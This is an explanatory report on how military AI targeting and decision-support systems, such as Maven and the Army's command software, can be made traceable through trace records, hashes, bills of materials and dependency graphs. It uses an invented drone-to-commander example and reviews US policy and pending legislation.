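# Tracing what military systems delegate to data pipelines, AI models and hardware accelerators

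## What a military system hands over to its automated parts

Armed forces now make many intelligence and targeting decisions with the help of decision-support systems, software that recommends or ranks options but leaves the decision to a human. Such a system usually has several parts. Cameras and other sensors feed databases and AI models, the models run on specialised chips, and further software sorts and condenses the results before they reach a screen. Each part determines something that the human decision depends on. The whole sequence is a delegation chain, and the point where one part's output becomes the next part's input is a hand-off.

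Delegation is sometimes explicit, as when a commander orders that software search a night's drone video for missile launchers. Far more often it is implicit. An engineer sets a threshold during testing, a supplier ships a default that nobody changes, or a database entry goes years without review. In a later operation, that threshold, default or entry determines a choice that no one there knew was being made. Yilma Makonnen describes a similar problem in *Epistemic Delegation* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). States rely on private systems to produce and interpret the knowledge behind military decisions, so filtering and ranking have already shaped what a commander sees before the commander decides anything. Makonnen is mainly concerned about private companies and foreign partners, but the point applies equally to software that a military writes for itself.

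### The systems in use in 2026

The Maven Smart System, built by the company Palantir, is the main AI-supported platform for intelligence and targeting at the Pentagon (the US defence department, also called the Department of War since 2025). The Washington think tank CSIS explains in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that the wider Maven programme also includes software for automated target recognition, and that the platform draws on this software along with many other data feeds. The model that labels an object is therefore separate from the platform that displays the label. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, lists satellite imagery, troop records and the status of supplies among the other feeds.

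Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to figures from James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, that Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. At the same conference, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. That is roughly 340 a day, or one every four minutes. The average is a poor guide to how long any one analyst had, since many worked at once, and Stanley's figure doesn't show how much each strike relied on the software. About 6 million pages of text also pass through the system each day, according to officials cited by Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

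The US Army's new command system, Next Generation Command and Control, combines more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors in one interface, built around software from the defence company Anduril, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. In October 2026 the Army contracted nine companies to write applications for the system. Ceder (2026) reported in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* that these will run on a common data layer that Anduril, Palantir, Raft and Striveworks built with the Army. Which applications are running can also change during use. In one test, Axios reported, monitoring tools detected odd behaviour in an application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it.

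### An invented chain, from camera to commander

Most of how these systems work is secret, so the example here is invented, including all its settings and numbers. In it, footage from a drone camera leads to a target nomination, which is a proposal that a commander treat something as a target. The process goes through six automated parts and then two people.

| Part (invented example) | What it does | What it settles |
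|---|---|---|
| Drone camera | Records 30 frames a second | Which ground anyone can look at, and how sharply |
| Frame selection | Keeps 2 frames a second and drops 28 | Which moments exist for the rest of the chain |
| Object detector on an onboard accelerator | Draws boxes round objects, labels and scores them, and passes on those scoring 0.80 or more | What counts as an object, and of what kind |
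| Tracker | Joins boxes from successive frames and starts a track after three | Whether several sightings are one moving thing |
| Match against a target database | Finds the nearest entry within 50 metres of the track | What the place is |
| Language-model summary | Turns the track and the entry into a few lines of text | Which facts the analyst reads, and which drop out |
| Analyst | Nominates the target or rejects it | Whether the case goes to the commander |
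| Commander | Authorises or refuses | Whether to act |

The detector is a neural network. Training sets its weights, the numbers (often millions of them) that determine how it responds to an image. Running the network on a new image is called inference. The accelerator is a chip, such as a graphics processor, that does the arithmetic of inference quickly; the term here includes the driver and firmware that operate the chip. The network returns a confidence score between 0 and 1 with each box. A score of 0.80 does not mean that eight in ten such boxes are right unless someone has compared scores with the truth on similar footage and adjusted them to fit.

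Suppose, in the same invented example, that a lorry crosses the picture for three seconds. Frame selection keeps six frames, and the detector labels the lorry "military truck" in all of them, with scores of 0.74, 0.81, 0.79, 0.83, 0.77 and 0.82. Three of these scores clear the pass mark, which is the minimum the tracker needs to start a track. The analyst's screen shows the average of those three, 0.82. The average over all six frames, 0.79, is below the pass mark, and no later part of the chain receives it. If the pass mark had been 0.82, only two boxes would have gone through, the tracker would not have started a track, and nothing would have appeared on the analyst's screen.

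The track ends beside a building. The nearest database entry, last reviewed six years ago, lists it as a vehicle depot. The language model writes that a military truck has stopped at a known depot. That sentence doesn't contradict the model's input, but it omits the scores and the review date.

The analyst still has a real choice, but it is narrower than it appears because nobody decided that a six-year-old entry was good enough for this purpose, or that three frames out of six should count as a sighting. The matching software had no rule about the age of entries, and the three-frame rule came with the tracker. Where to fly the camera is the only thing settled by the automated parts that a person plausibly chose for this mission.

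### Trace records, hashes and signatures

To find out afterwards how the nomination came about, an investigator needs a trace record of each hand-off, showing what came in, what acted on it, what went out, when, and on whose authority. For the detector, the record includes the frame, the weights, the pass mark, the boxes with their scores, the time, and the name of whoever released that version for use. It should include the rejected boxes as well as those that passed, because otherwise the investigator, like the analyst, won't see the 0.79 score.

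File names are poor evidence in such a record, because two drones may carry different files under the same name. Engineers therefore store a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, which can be written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing even one bit gives a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build another file with the same hash as a given file. An investigator who has the weights file can recompute its hash and compare it with the one in the record.

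A hash alone does not identify who supplied the file, and anyone able to swap the file might also swap the hash stored beside it. A digital signature addresses both problems. The signer uses a private key, which is a secret number, to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. Neither technique checks whether the contents are true, so a database with an intact hash and a valid signature can still list a clinic as a depot.

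### What a trace leaves unexplained

Traceability means being able to establish which frame, weights and settings led to the nomination, while explainability means being able to establish why the model gave the output it did. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German sensor maker HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes a scenario that shows the difference. Software on a submarine classifies a vessel in the periscope image, and its scores for "military" and "civilian" are too close to support a decision. A heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that raised each score, shows that a harpoon on what is really a fishing boat has pushed up the military score. Even a complete trace record of that run, with the image, the model version and both scores, would not show the harpoon's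 effect. The heatmap would not show whether the submarine was running the approved weights.

HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB use "traceability" for both ideas and also for logging and auditing, so anyone reading military documents has to check which sense is meant. Decision support usually has several layers, and they want transparency for each layer and for the layers in combination, which they call highly challenging. The lorry example shows why the combination matters. Explaining the detector's six scores would not account for the nomination, which came from the scores, the pass mark, the rule of three and an old database entry acting together.

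In related work, researchers propose keeping records of the people involved as well as the software. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) builds on a proposal called reviewability, under which an organisation records suitable information about the whole process, starting with how it defined the problem the algorithm was meant to solve. On that view, tracing a pass mark of 0.80 should identify who chose it and what test results that person had at the time.

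Public transparency is also separate from record-keeping, because an office can publish a good deal about its AI programmes without keeping usable trace records, or keep excellent records and classify them all. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI office took a new name, the Super Intelligence Office, and a redesigned website in November 2026, and that experts urged it to tell the public as much as its predecessor had.

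### Who needs to see the chain, and how soon

The operator, the person using the system during a mission, has only minutes, so a full set of trace records would be useless to the analyst in the example. The age of the depot entry and the three frames that fell short would be useful. The submarine design in the German white paper follows this principle by showing a warning across the main screen whenever the classifier's confidence is low and the software needs the user's judgement.

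A maintainer keeps the system working and has days to trace a fault. If a supplier reports that one version of the weights mislabels lorries with canvas covers, the maintainer must find every drone that ran that version and every nomination that followed from it, across many missions. This requires lineage, the links from a data item back to its sources and forward to everything software made from it.

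The investigator examines events afterwards, perhaps years later. By then the unit has replaced the model, the people have moved to other posts, and some of them have reasons to prefer one account. The investigator needs complete records and evidence that nobody has altered them, while speed hardly matters.

In Small Wars Journal, Makonnen distinguishes operational visibility from process visibility, arguing that a platform may give its users a clearer picture of the battlefield while the institutions that must oversee it cannot reconstruct how it made that picture. Makonnen also concedes that such platforms may preserve better logs than the scattered procedures they replace. Oversight therefore depends in large part on whether anyone asked for the logs when the system was designed and bought.

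### The ideas behind tracing

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that handing consequential functions to computers was eroding accountability. Part of her argument was the problem of "many hands", where many people contribute to an outcome and it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. She, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues revisited the warning for data-driven systems in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022).

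*Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) turned this into something engineers could work on. Provenance is the documented origin and history of a piece of data, a model or a chip. Scientists had long recorded it for data so that others could repeat their work, and Singh and colleagues proposed recording it for decisions. Decision provenance covers the inputs that led to a decision or action, the organisations involved, and the effects that followed. They chose to follow data because it connects the parts of the system, and because people usually lose sight of it when it crosses a boundary between programs or organisations. A faulty sensor can cause failures far away, with nothing at the point of failure to indicate the cause.

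They acknowledged the obstacles. Records can grow too large and complex to use, different audiences need different amounts of detail, and the records may themselves be sensitive. Trust is a harder problem, because the organisations that keep the records are often the ones the records could incriminate or clear. Provenance also mostly shows an auditor where to look, so the auditor still has to examine the model it leads to.

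*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that developers who build on other companies' services delegate control over much of the underlying technology. Faults then spread downstream to customers who may notice only some unexpected behaviour. Testing each part separately gives limited assurance, because statistical guarantees that hold for each part may not hold for the combination. The chain may also differ between runs, since one part's output can determine which part comes next, so a diagram from the design phase cannot replace a record of the run. In the invented example, a detection at 0.79 ends the chain at the detector, and quarantining an application in the Army's system would reroute or break whatever had depended on it.

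Cobbe and colleagues also describe an "accountability horizon", the point beyond which an organisation cannot see along its own chain. Most organisations know whom they deal with directly, and perhaps whom those partners deal with, but little more. *Position is Power* (2025) finds the same limit inside language-model products, where each organisation in the chain can add a system prompt, a standing instruction to the model, but can see only its own. The summary in the example might be produced under instructions from the model's developer, the integrator and the unit, with nobody able to read all three. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that a risk may arise purely from the way technologies interact, in which case no supplier knew of it.

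These arguments come from civilian markets, where a small customer accepts a cloud provider's standard contract or goes without. The Pentagon has more leverage. Vincent reported that the Marine Corps describes the Maven Smart System as government-owned and contractor-operated, with data and interfaces that belong to the department. A buyer in that position can require trace records in the contract. But secrecy hides parts of the supply chain that would be visible in a civilian one, and even for civilian chains, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have done relatively little to document who supplies whom.

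The third idea comes from philosophy. Diplomats and campaigners had settled on "meaningful human control" as the standard for autonomous weapons without saying exactly what it required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of humans and the relevant facts of its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and to understand that others may justly hold that person to account for those effects.

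The usual alternative is to insist on a human "in the loop". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that a human can be present without having control. A person may press a button when a light comes on, with too little information to do anything else, or may influence one part of a process but not the part that matters morally. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* argues that people cannot effectively supervise systems that work at a pace and scale far beyond their own. Some scholars hold that a human must approve each attack close to the moment it happens, while others think that humans can keep control without this if commanders follow proper targeting procedures beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control can work at a distance, but doubt that procedures suffice, because requiring commanders to understand a system does not ensure that they do.

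They argue that operators must check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make that check impossible or unduly hard. Their example is a pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system. If the check fails through no fault of the operator, responsibility traces back to people further up the chain. The condition has been influential well outside weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review of the medical literature, found tracing in 17 of its records and tracking in 12. It also quotes a recommendation from the engineers' association IEEE that automated weapons have audit trails.

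However, an audit trail does not satisfy the tracing condition, because every hand-off can be perfectly recorded without anyone having understood what the parts would do together. The condition is also hard to apply to systems built by sixty vendors. If it requires one person who understands the entire chain, perhaps nobody qualifies, but if it only requires someone who understands each part, it would miss risks that arise between the parts. In the invented example, the detector's supplier could defend the pass mark of 0.80 and the tracker's supplier could defend the rule of three, but nobody was responsible for working out that the two together would turn six doubtful sightings of a lorry into a confident one.

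## What the rules require to be traceable

Since 2020, Pentagon policy has required the department's AI to be traceable. The policy mostly concerns how engineers design and document a system, so a programme could follow it closely and still have no record of how the lorry in the invented example became a target nomination.

### The Pentagon's principle and its weapons directive

The wording dates from 2019, when the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, proposed five ethical principles for military AI in its *AI Principles*. Under the traceable principle, "technical experts" should have an appropriate understanding of the Defense Department's AI, including "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted the principles with some changes in February 2020. "Should" became "will", and "technical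 experts" became "relevant personnel", which can include an analyst, a commander or a military lawyer.

Neither version mentions a record of an individual decision. Good design papers, delivered before the first mission, could satisfy both.

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), repeats the principle for weapons and adds a duty to design them with technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant ...". The directive requires what is "appropriate" given the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or of someone interfering with the system.

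Other parts of the directive give a reviewer specific things to ask for. Before the military fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, three senior officials must verify that a monitoring regime will detect changes in the weapon's surroundings, data inputs and use. If a programme decides that its weapon is exempt from that approval, it should document the decision before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the duty to make data sources auditable.

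The directive does not list what a log must contain or set a period for keeping it.

### Allied rules and international law

In 2021 NATO adopted principles of responsible use that put explainability and traceability under one heading, under which AI should be "appropriately understandable and transparent". Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted a similar principle of understanding in 2022. Its 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, applies across defence, so it covers decision-support software as well as weapons. Australian programmes are subject to their defence department's 2025 *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*.

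The law of armed conflict obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military one, but it does not require them to keep a log. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warned that automation bias (people's tendency to defer to a machine) and opaque models weaken a decision-maker's ability to apply the law, and that states may come to treat a probability as a legal assessment. A trace record could show afterwards that a commander had treated a probability this way, but it would not have prevented it.

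### Security duties in the 2026 defence act

Congress approached the subject through security. Section 1512 of the US defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, gave the Pentagon until 16 June 2026 to adopt a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity and governance of AI systems. Section 1513 requires a framework for mitigating the security risks of AI that the department buys, and a status report on the framework was due to Congress on the same day. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* connects this requirement to warnings that commercial AI gives adversaries more weaknesses to exploit. The Institute for Law & AI also highlights the act's provisions on assessing AI models and on waivers for autonomous weapons.

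These duties matter for tracing because an investigator cannot rely on a record of which model ran if someone could have swapped the model unnoticed. The duties don't require anyone to record what the model did. A reviewer should ask which version of the section 1512 policy a programme follows, and whether its contract includes the section 1513 requirements.

### Decision support falls outside the weapons directive

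Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed platforms, as well as autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The Maven Smart System recommends targets but does not fire weapons, so the directive's more specific duty to make data sources auditable does not cover it. The traceable principle still applies, because Esper adopted the principles for all of the department's AI.

In the invented example, what the directive covers depends on whether the drone is armed. If it carries a missile, the camera and the onboard detector are parts of a weapon system, and the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon expressly includes software that identifies potential targets and cues them to an operator. If the drone is unarmed, the directive does not cover the same detector with the same pass mark, even when another aircraft carries out the strike. It is less clear whether the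 directive covers the target database and the language-model summary. A reviewer could argue that a database feeding an armed drone is one of the drone's "data sources", a supplier could reply that the database belongs to a separate command platform, and the directive does not settle which is right.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a wider disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon and favours updating the Pentagon's definitions. Even a better definition of weapons would not cover software that only advises.

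The rationale for excluding decision support is that a human selects the target, so the ordinary law and procedures of targeting apply to that human. But the pace of the Iran campaign makes this safeguard hard to rely on. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer that a government version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, contributed to Maven workflows. Those workflows helped direct more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours. US forces reportedly selected over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what they could process before Maven. The article questions whether people have meaningful control if they approve only the final output and never examine the data, assumptions or steps behind it. The analyst in the lorry example would be approving a target in this way.

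The House Armed Services Committee proposed to close the gap in its version of the defence bill for fiscal 2027. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the Pentagon last updated the directive in 2023, and the committee would have the Pentagon revise it to cover AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. The text names target development and weaponeering (choosing a weapon for a target). Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change". He said that in conventional planning, many people with different expertise check one another, while an AI planner's reasoning is almost impossible to follow. That is a reason to record the steps that the AI has replaced, since colleagues no longer see them.

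### A goal without a list of contents

Of the proposals, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a bill Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June 2026, comes closest to describing a log (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would require autonomous weapons and AI capabilities to keep records of "relevant target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions". The records would have to be good enough for someone to review, after an engagement, whether the system had complied with the act. This requirement is more useful than "auditable" because a reviewer can test whether the records meet it by trying to carry out that review for one past engagement.

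The bill still gives builders wide discretion. It applies "to the maximum extent practicable", and it does not define decision logic, specify fields or set a retention period. A supplier could store the nomination, the software's version number and the analyst's click, then argue that it had kept all three kinds of record. Those records would omit the three rejected sightings of the lorry unless someone had decided that they were "relevant".

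Kelly's bill would also create a central repository of incidents, modelled on aviation safety reporting. Units would have to report cases in which AI selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody fired. Rejected nominations would therefore need records too. If the analyst had noticed the depot's old review date and rejected the lorry as a target, a system that recorded only strikes would have lost the best warning about that database entry.

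The Senate committee's draft of the defence bill would require systems to keep records of target selection data and logic, and it includes an incident repository, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026). The reported bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), also has sections headed "Records retention requirement" and "Derived sourcing requirements for artificial intelligence outputs", and one on an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable parts list.

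The House committee's language would widen the directive's scope and the Senate committee's would require records, so both are needed to close the two gaps. On 8 December 2026 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text the two chambers had negotiated, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Negotiators often drop or soften what a committee wrote, so a builder should work from the act as signed and treat the summer drafts as a guide to what Congress may ask for next.

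A legal duty would still need enforcement. Tsotniashvili, a critic quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026), says that writing Directive 3000.09 into law is necessary but not sufficient, because without accountability mechanisms the law may preserve only the appearance of human control.

### The case for speed and the cuts to testing

In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon says that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfectly aligned AI. It aims to put the newest commercial models into service within 30 days of their public release. The strategy also provides for a body that can waive requirements not set by statute. In June, President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

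Some supporters of oversight share part of the concern. Bill Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in targeting "begs for legislative oversight", but he feared that Congress would be slow to loosen its controls as the technology improved.

Another article in Just Security counters that money and attention go disproportionately to speed, scale and "maximum lethality", while AI that could help forces comply with the law or protect civilians remains underfunded. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* asked Congress to put safeguards into the fiscal 2027 act. Because Directive 3000.09 is policy, the department can revise or waive it without asking Congress. A statute would remove that option.

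The dispute affects the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the office that independently checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut to 46, about half the previous number. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Yet the Senate draft would have the office ensure that covered systems work as expected against adaptive adversaries, and Kelly's bill would have it certify certain autonomous weapons and publish testing standards within 18 months.

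Directive 3000.09 makes the office responsible for setting standards for the data that programmes collect after fielding. This is its most important existing duty for tracing, though it gets little attention. A smaller office will have less time to write those standards, and the directive gives that task to no other office.

Less testing beforehand also makes records from operations more important. Just Security reports that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Testing in different weather revealed that drop. If a model arrives 30 days after its release with little testing, trace records may provide the first evidence that it fails in snow, if they include the conditions and the model version. The Pentagon's case for speed is therefore a reason to log more. Logging takes design effort and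 storage, but it need not delay a release as months of trials do.

### The questions a trace must answer

The rules above lead to a working list of questions. The questions about footage and database entries come from the duty to make data sources auditable. Those about models, chips and altered records come from the security provisions, and those about outputs and the operator come from Kelly's clause. The question about thresholds comes from the traceable principle, which covers design procedure and documentation.

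General records law limits what US agencies may destroy, but none of the directives or bills described here sets how long to keep trace records, so the periods in the table are proposals. If a nomination led to the use of force, its trace records should be permanent, because war crimes within the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court have no time limit for prosecution. The military can delete records of other nominations when it retires the system. It has to keep anything that several nominations share, such as a set of weights, for as long as it keeps any of their records, or a hash in an old record will point to a file that no longer exists.

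| Question | Who asks | How soon they need the answer | How long to keep the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| What footage did the system keep, and what did it discard? | Investigator | Days | As long as the nomination's records |
| Which database entry did it use, and when did someone last check that entry? | Operator | Seconds | As long as the nomination's records, in the wording of that day |
| Which model and settings produced the output? | Maintainer | Hours | Until the last nomination that used them is off file |
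| Which chip, driver and firmware ran the model, and who approved the combination? | Maintainer | Hours | Until the last nomination that used them is off file |
| What did each part pass on, and what did it reject? | Investigator | Days | As long as the nomination's records |
| How often are such outputs wrong in conditions like these? | Operator | Seconds | As long as the model's own records |
| Who chose each threshold or default, and on what evidence? | Investigator | Weeks | As long as the model's own records |
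| What did the operator see and do, and in how much time? | Investigator | Days | As long as the nomination's records |
| Who authorised the action, and under which rules of engagement? | Commander | Minutes | As long as the nomination's records |
| Which other nominations relied on the same part or entry? | Maintainer | Hours | Until the last linked nomination is off file |
| Has anyone altered these records? | Investigator | Days | As long as the records themselves |

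### The list applied to the lorry

Suppose the system in the invented example stores only what appeared on the analyst's screen, the analyst's nomination and the commander's authorisation. An investigator could then establish what the analyst saw and who authorised the strike, but very little else. The record would include the score of 0.82, but not the fact that three of the six sightings had fallen short.

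The camera recorded 90 frames in the three seconds the lorry was in view, and the software kept six. The other 84 may be too large to send from the drone, but the trace can at least record the rule that discarded them and whether the drone still holds the original footage. The trace also needs to include the detector's rejected scores, its pass mark and the identity of the chip. It should include the tracker's rule of three and the 50-metre limit for matching a track to a building as well, because a record of the AI model alone would miss these settings.

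An investigator needs a copy of the depot entry as it stood that day. If a clerk corrects the entry a month later, the live database will show a clinic, with nothing to explain why anyone read "depot". A Just Security article mentions reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Nobody has publicly attributed that strike to an AI error, and the Pentagon had not publicly completed its investigation when the article appeared. To establish whether someone bypassed such a warning, investigators need the old entry, its review date and proof of whether the warning reached the person deciding.

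Nobody in the example knows how often a box scoring 0.80 is wrong, and they could not find out through better logging. A bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin would require evidence that AI used in applying force makes no more errors than trained human operators. Testing the detector against that standard would provide its error rate, but measuring the error rate of the nomination would require testing the whole chain.

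The unit may also not be able to find out why the pass mark is 0.80, because the detector's supplier chose it and may hold the only test results. Descriptions of who owns Maven also differ, with the Marine Corps calling it government-owned and Tech Policy Press describing it as Palantir's property, licensed to the Army. A contract can specify in advance which settings, test results and logs the supplier must hand over, how quickly, and what happens to them if the supplier loses the contract or goes out of business.

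## Listing the components and finding the unlisted ones

A buyer can use a contract to obtain records only for parts it knows about. Manufacturers have long kept a bill of materials for each product, a list of everything that goes into it. Software engineers adopted the idea in machine-readable form and added each component's supplier and dependencies, which are the other components it needs to work. A military AI system needs such lists for its software, AI models and hardware. Even good lists have gaps, so an engineer also has to search the system for undeclared parts.

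### The three lists

| Bill of materials | What it covers | Who usually writes it | Common formats | When it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Programs, libraries and firmware | The software's supplier, using automated tools | SPDX, CycloneDX | At the next release or patch |
| AI | Models, the data behind them and the system around them | The model's developer, then the integrator | The same two, with extra fields for AI | When someone retrains, fine-tunes or compresses the model, or a host replaces it |
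| Hardware | Boards, chips and their makers | The equipment's manufacturer | CycloneDX, or the manufacturer's own | When the factory substitutes a part or a workshop swaps a board |

In July, CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, set out the current baseline for listing software components in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). Its 17 partners on the document included the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon. The document creates no legal duty, but a buyer can copy its 17 data fields into a contract. Eight of the fields describe a component: its name, version, producer, licence, identifiers and dependencies, a hash of the file, and the method that produced the hash. The other nine describe the list itself, including its author, date, version and signature.

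One new field records whether the author made the list before, during or after the build, the step that turns source code into a program a computer can run. A list made from source code before the build shows what the programmers meant to include, which can differ from what went into the finished program.

The biggest change since the 2021 version is that CISA now asks for all dependencies, not only top-level ones. This includes transitive dependencies, which are the components that other dependencies need. The best-known case for listing them is Log4j, a free library for writing log messages. When attackers began exploiting a flaw in Log4j in December 2021, Google engineers found that the flaw was more than one level down in over 80% of the affected Java packages.

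CISA wants recipients to be able to conclude that a newly reported flaw in a library does not affect them if the library is not on their list. When the list is incomplete, that conclusion is just as tempting but no longer safe. Whoever writes the list should therefore mark each missing item as either unknown or withheld, so that buyers can tell which items they need to investigate and which they need to negotiate over.

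Authors may leave out non-code files, although they may include configuration files that affect security. In the invented example, the pass mark of 0.80, the tracker's rule of three and the 50-metre limit would probably all be in configuration files. A supplier could meet every minimum without listing these files, so the buyer should ask for them explicitly.

The SPDX and CycloneDX formats both record components and the links between them in a form that people and computers can read. SPDX grew out of efforts to track software licences, and CycloneDX came from the security community. CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used format, so the choice of format matters less than whether the supplier fills in the fields.

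Each new version of the software needs a new list. This is hard to arrange for hosted software, which may change so often that CISA fears the lists would overwhelm both the supplier and the customer. It suggests that customers could fetch snapshots automatically instead. Each trace record should include the version and hash of the bill of materials in force at the time, because an investigator who has only the latest list will be looking at a different system from the one that was running.

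### The G7's minimum elements for AI

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its minimum elements for an AI bill of materials in May. The cybersecurity agencies of the seven countries, including CISA, produced the document with the European Commission. Its 50 elements, grouped into seven clusters, supplement the fields of an ordinary software bill of materials.

The metadata cluster has ten elements that describe the list itself. The system cluster has nine, covering the system's name, version, producer and purpose, its components, and the data that flows between them. The data flow element is the most useful for tracing because it gives a first map of the hand-offs. For the lorry, it would show that the detector sends bounding boxes to the tracker and that the summary service sends text to an outside model.

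The model cluster is the largest. Its 13 elements include the model's producer, version, training methods and known limitations, a hash of its weights, and its lineage, such as the model that developers fine-tuned to make it. If engineers compress the detector to fit the drone's accelerator, the compressed copy has a different hash and needs its own entry, with a link to the original.

Ten elements describe datasets, including where they came from, who collected and labelled them, and how sensitive they are. These elements are meant for training and test data. The target database would appear in the system cluster as a component, and no element covers when someone last reviewed each entry. A supplier could complete the list without revealing that the depot entry was six years old.

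The infrastructure cluster's two elements are the software needed to run the system, including firmware, and a link to an existing hardware bill of materials. If the manufacturer never wrote one, there is nothing to link to. A list of approved firmware also doesn't prove which firmware a particular chip is running.

Four elements cover security controls, compliance, policy and known vulnerabilities. The last two cover performance, but only robustness against attack and operational figures such as uptime and delay, not how often the model is wrong. A developer could report error rates under known limitations, but a buyer who wants them should ask for them.

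The group also considered an element for a system's level of autonomy or decision-making. It accepted that this would help people judge the damage a compromised system could do, but left it out, noting that countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as safety requirements. This omission is serious for a military buyer because no other element would describe delegation directly. The buyer can easily fix it by requiring one more line for each component, stating what that component determines, as in the table that introduced the invented chain.

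The elements are voluntary, and ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects them to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). Suppliers may resist them. When the US Army asked industry about an AI bill of materials for Project Linchpin, its programme for supplying AI models to intelligence and sensor systems, companies worried about exposing their intellectual property. In 2024 Young Bang, then a senior Army acquisition official, said the Army would settle for something more like a baseball card, with a few statistics about each algorithm and its intended use. Such a card may help a commander choose between models, but it is little use to a maintainer who needs to know which drones carry a faulty library.

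### From lists to a dependency graph

Engineers can then combine the lists into a graph. Each part is a point, with an arrow to everything it directly needs, whether code, hardware or another part's output. The table breaks the invented chain into a dozen parts. The only one not mentioned before is the import tool, which loads entries into the target database.

| Part (invented example) | Direct dependencies, according to the lists | How many other parts rely on it, directly or indirectly |
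|---|---|---|
| Summary service | Hosted language model, matching software | 0 |
| Hosted language model | None listed | 1 |
| Matching software | Tracker, target database | 1 |
| Target database | Import tool | 2 |
| Import tool | None listed | 3 |
| Tracker | Detector program | 2 |
| Detector program | Detector weights, inference runtime, frame selector | 3 |
| Detector weights | None listed | 4 |
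| Inference runtime (the program that runs the model) | Accelerator | 4 |
| Accelerator | None listed | 5 |
| Frame selector | Camera | 4 |
| Camera | None listed | 5 |

A program finds everything the tracker needs by starting with the tracker's direct dependencies, adding the dependencies of those, and repeating until nothing new turns up. The tracker needs the detector program, which needs the weights, the runtime and the frame selector, which in turn need the accelerator and the camera, making six parts in all. Following the arrows backwards gives the last column of the table. It also answers the maintainer's question about a faulty part. A bad accelerator driver could affect five other parts, including the summary the analyst reads.

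The same procedure shows whether two components are independent. If D(x) is the set of all parts that x needs, directly or indirectly, then x and y share the parts in D(x) ∩ D(y). D(tracker) has the six members above, and D(target database) has only the import tool. The intersection is empty, so the positions of the lorry and the depot seem to come from separate sources. An analyst who sees the two positions coincide on a map could reasonably take that as a sign that both are right.

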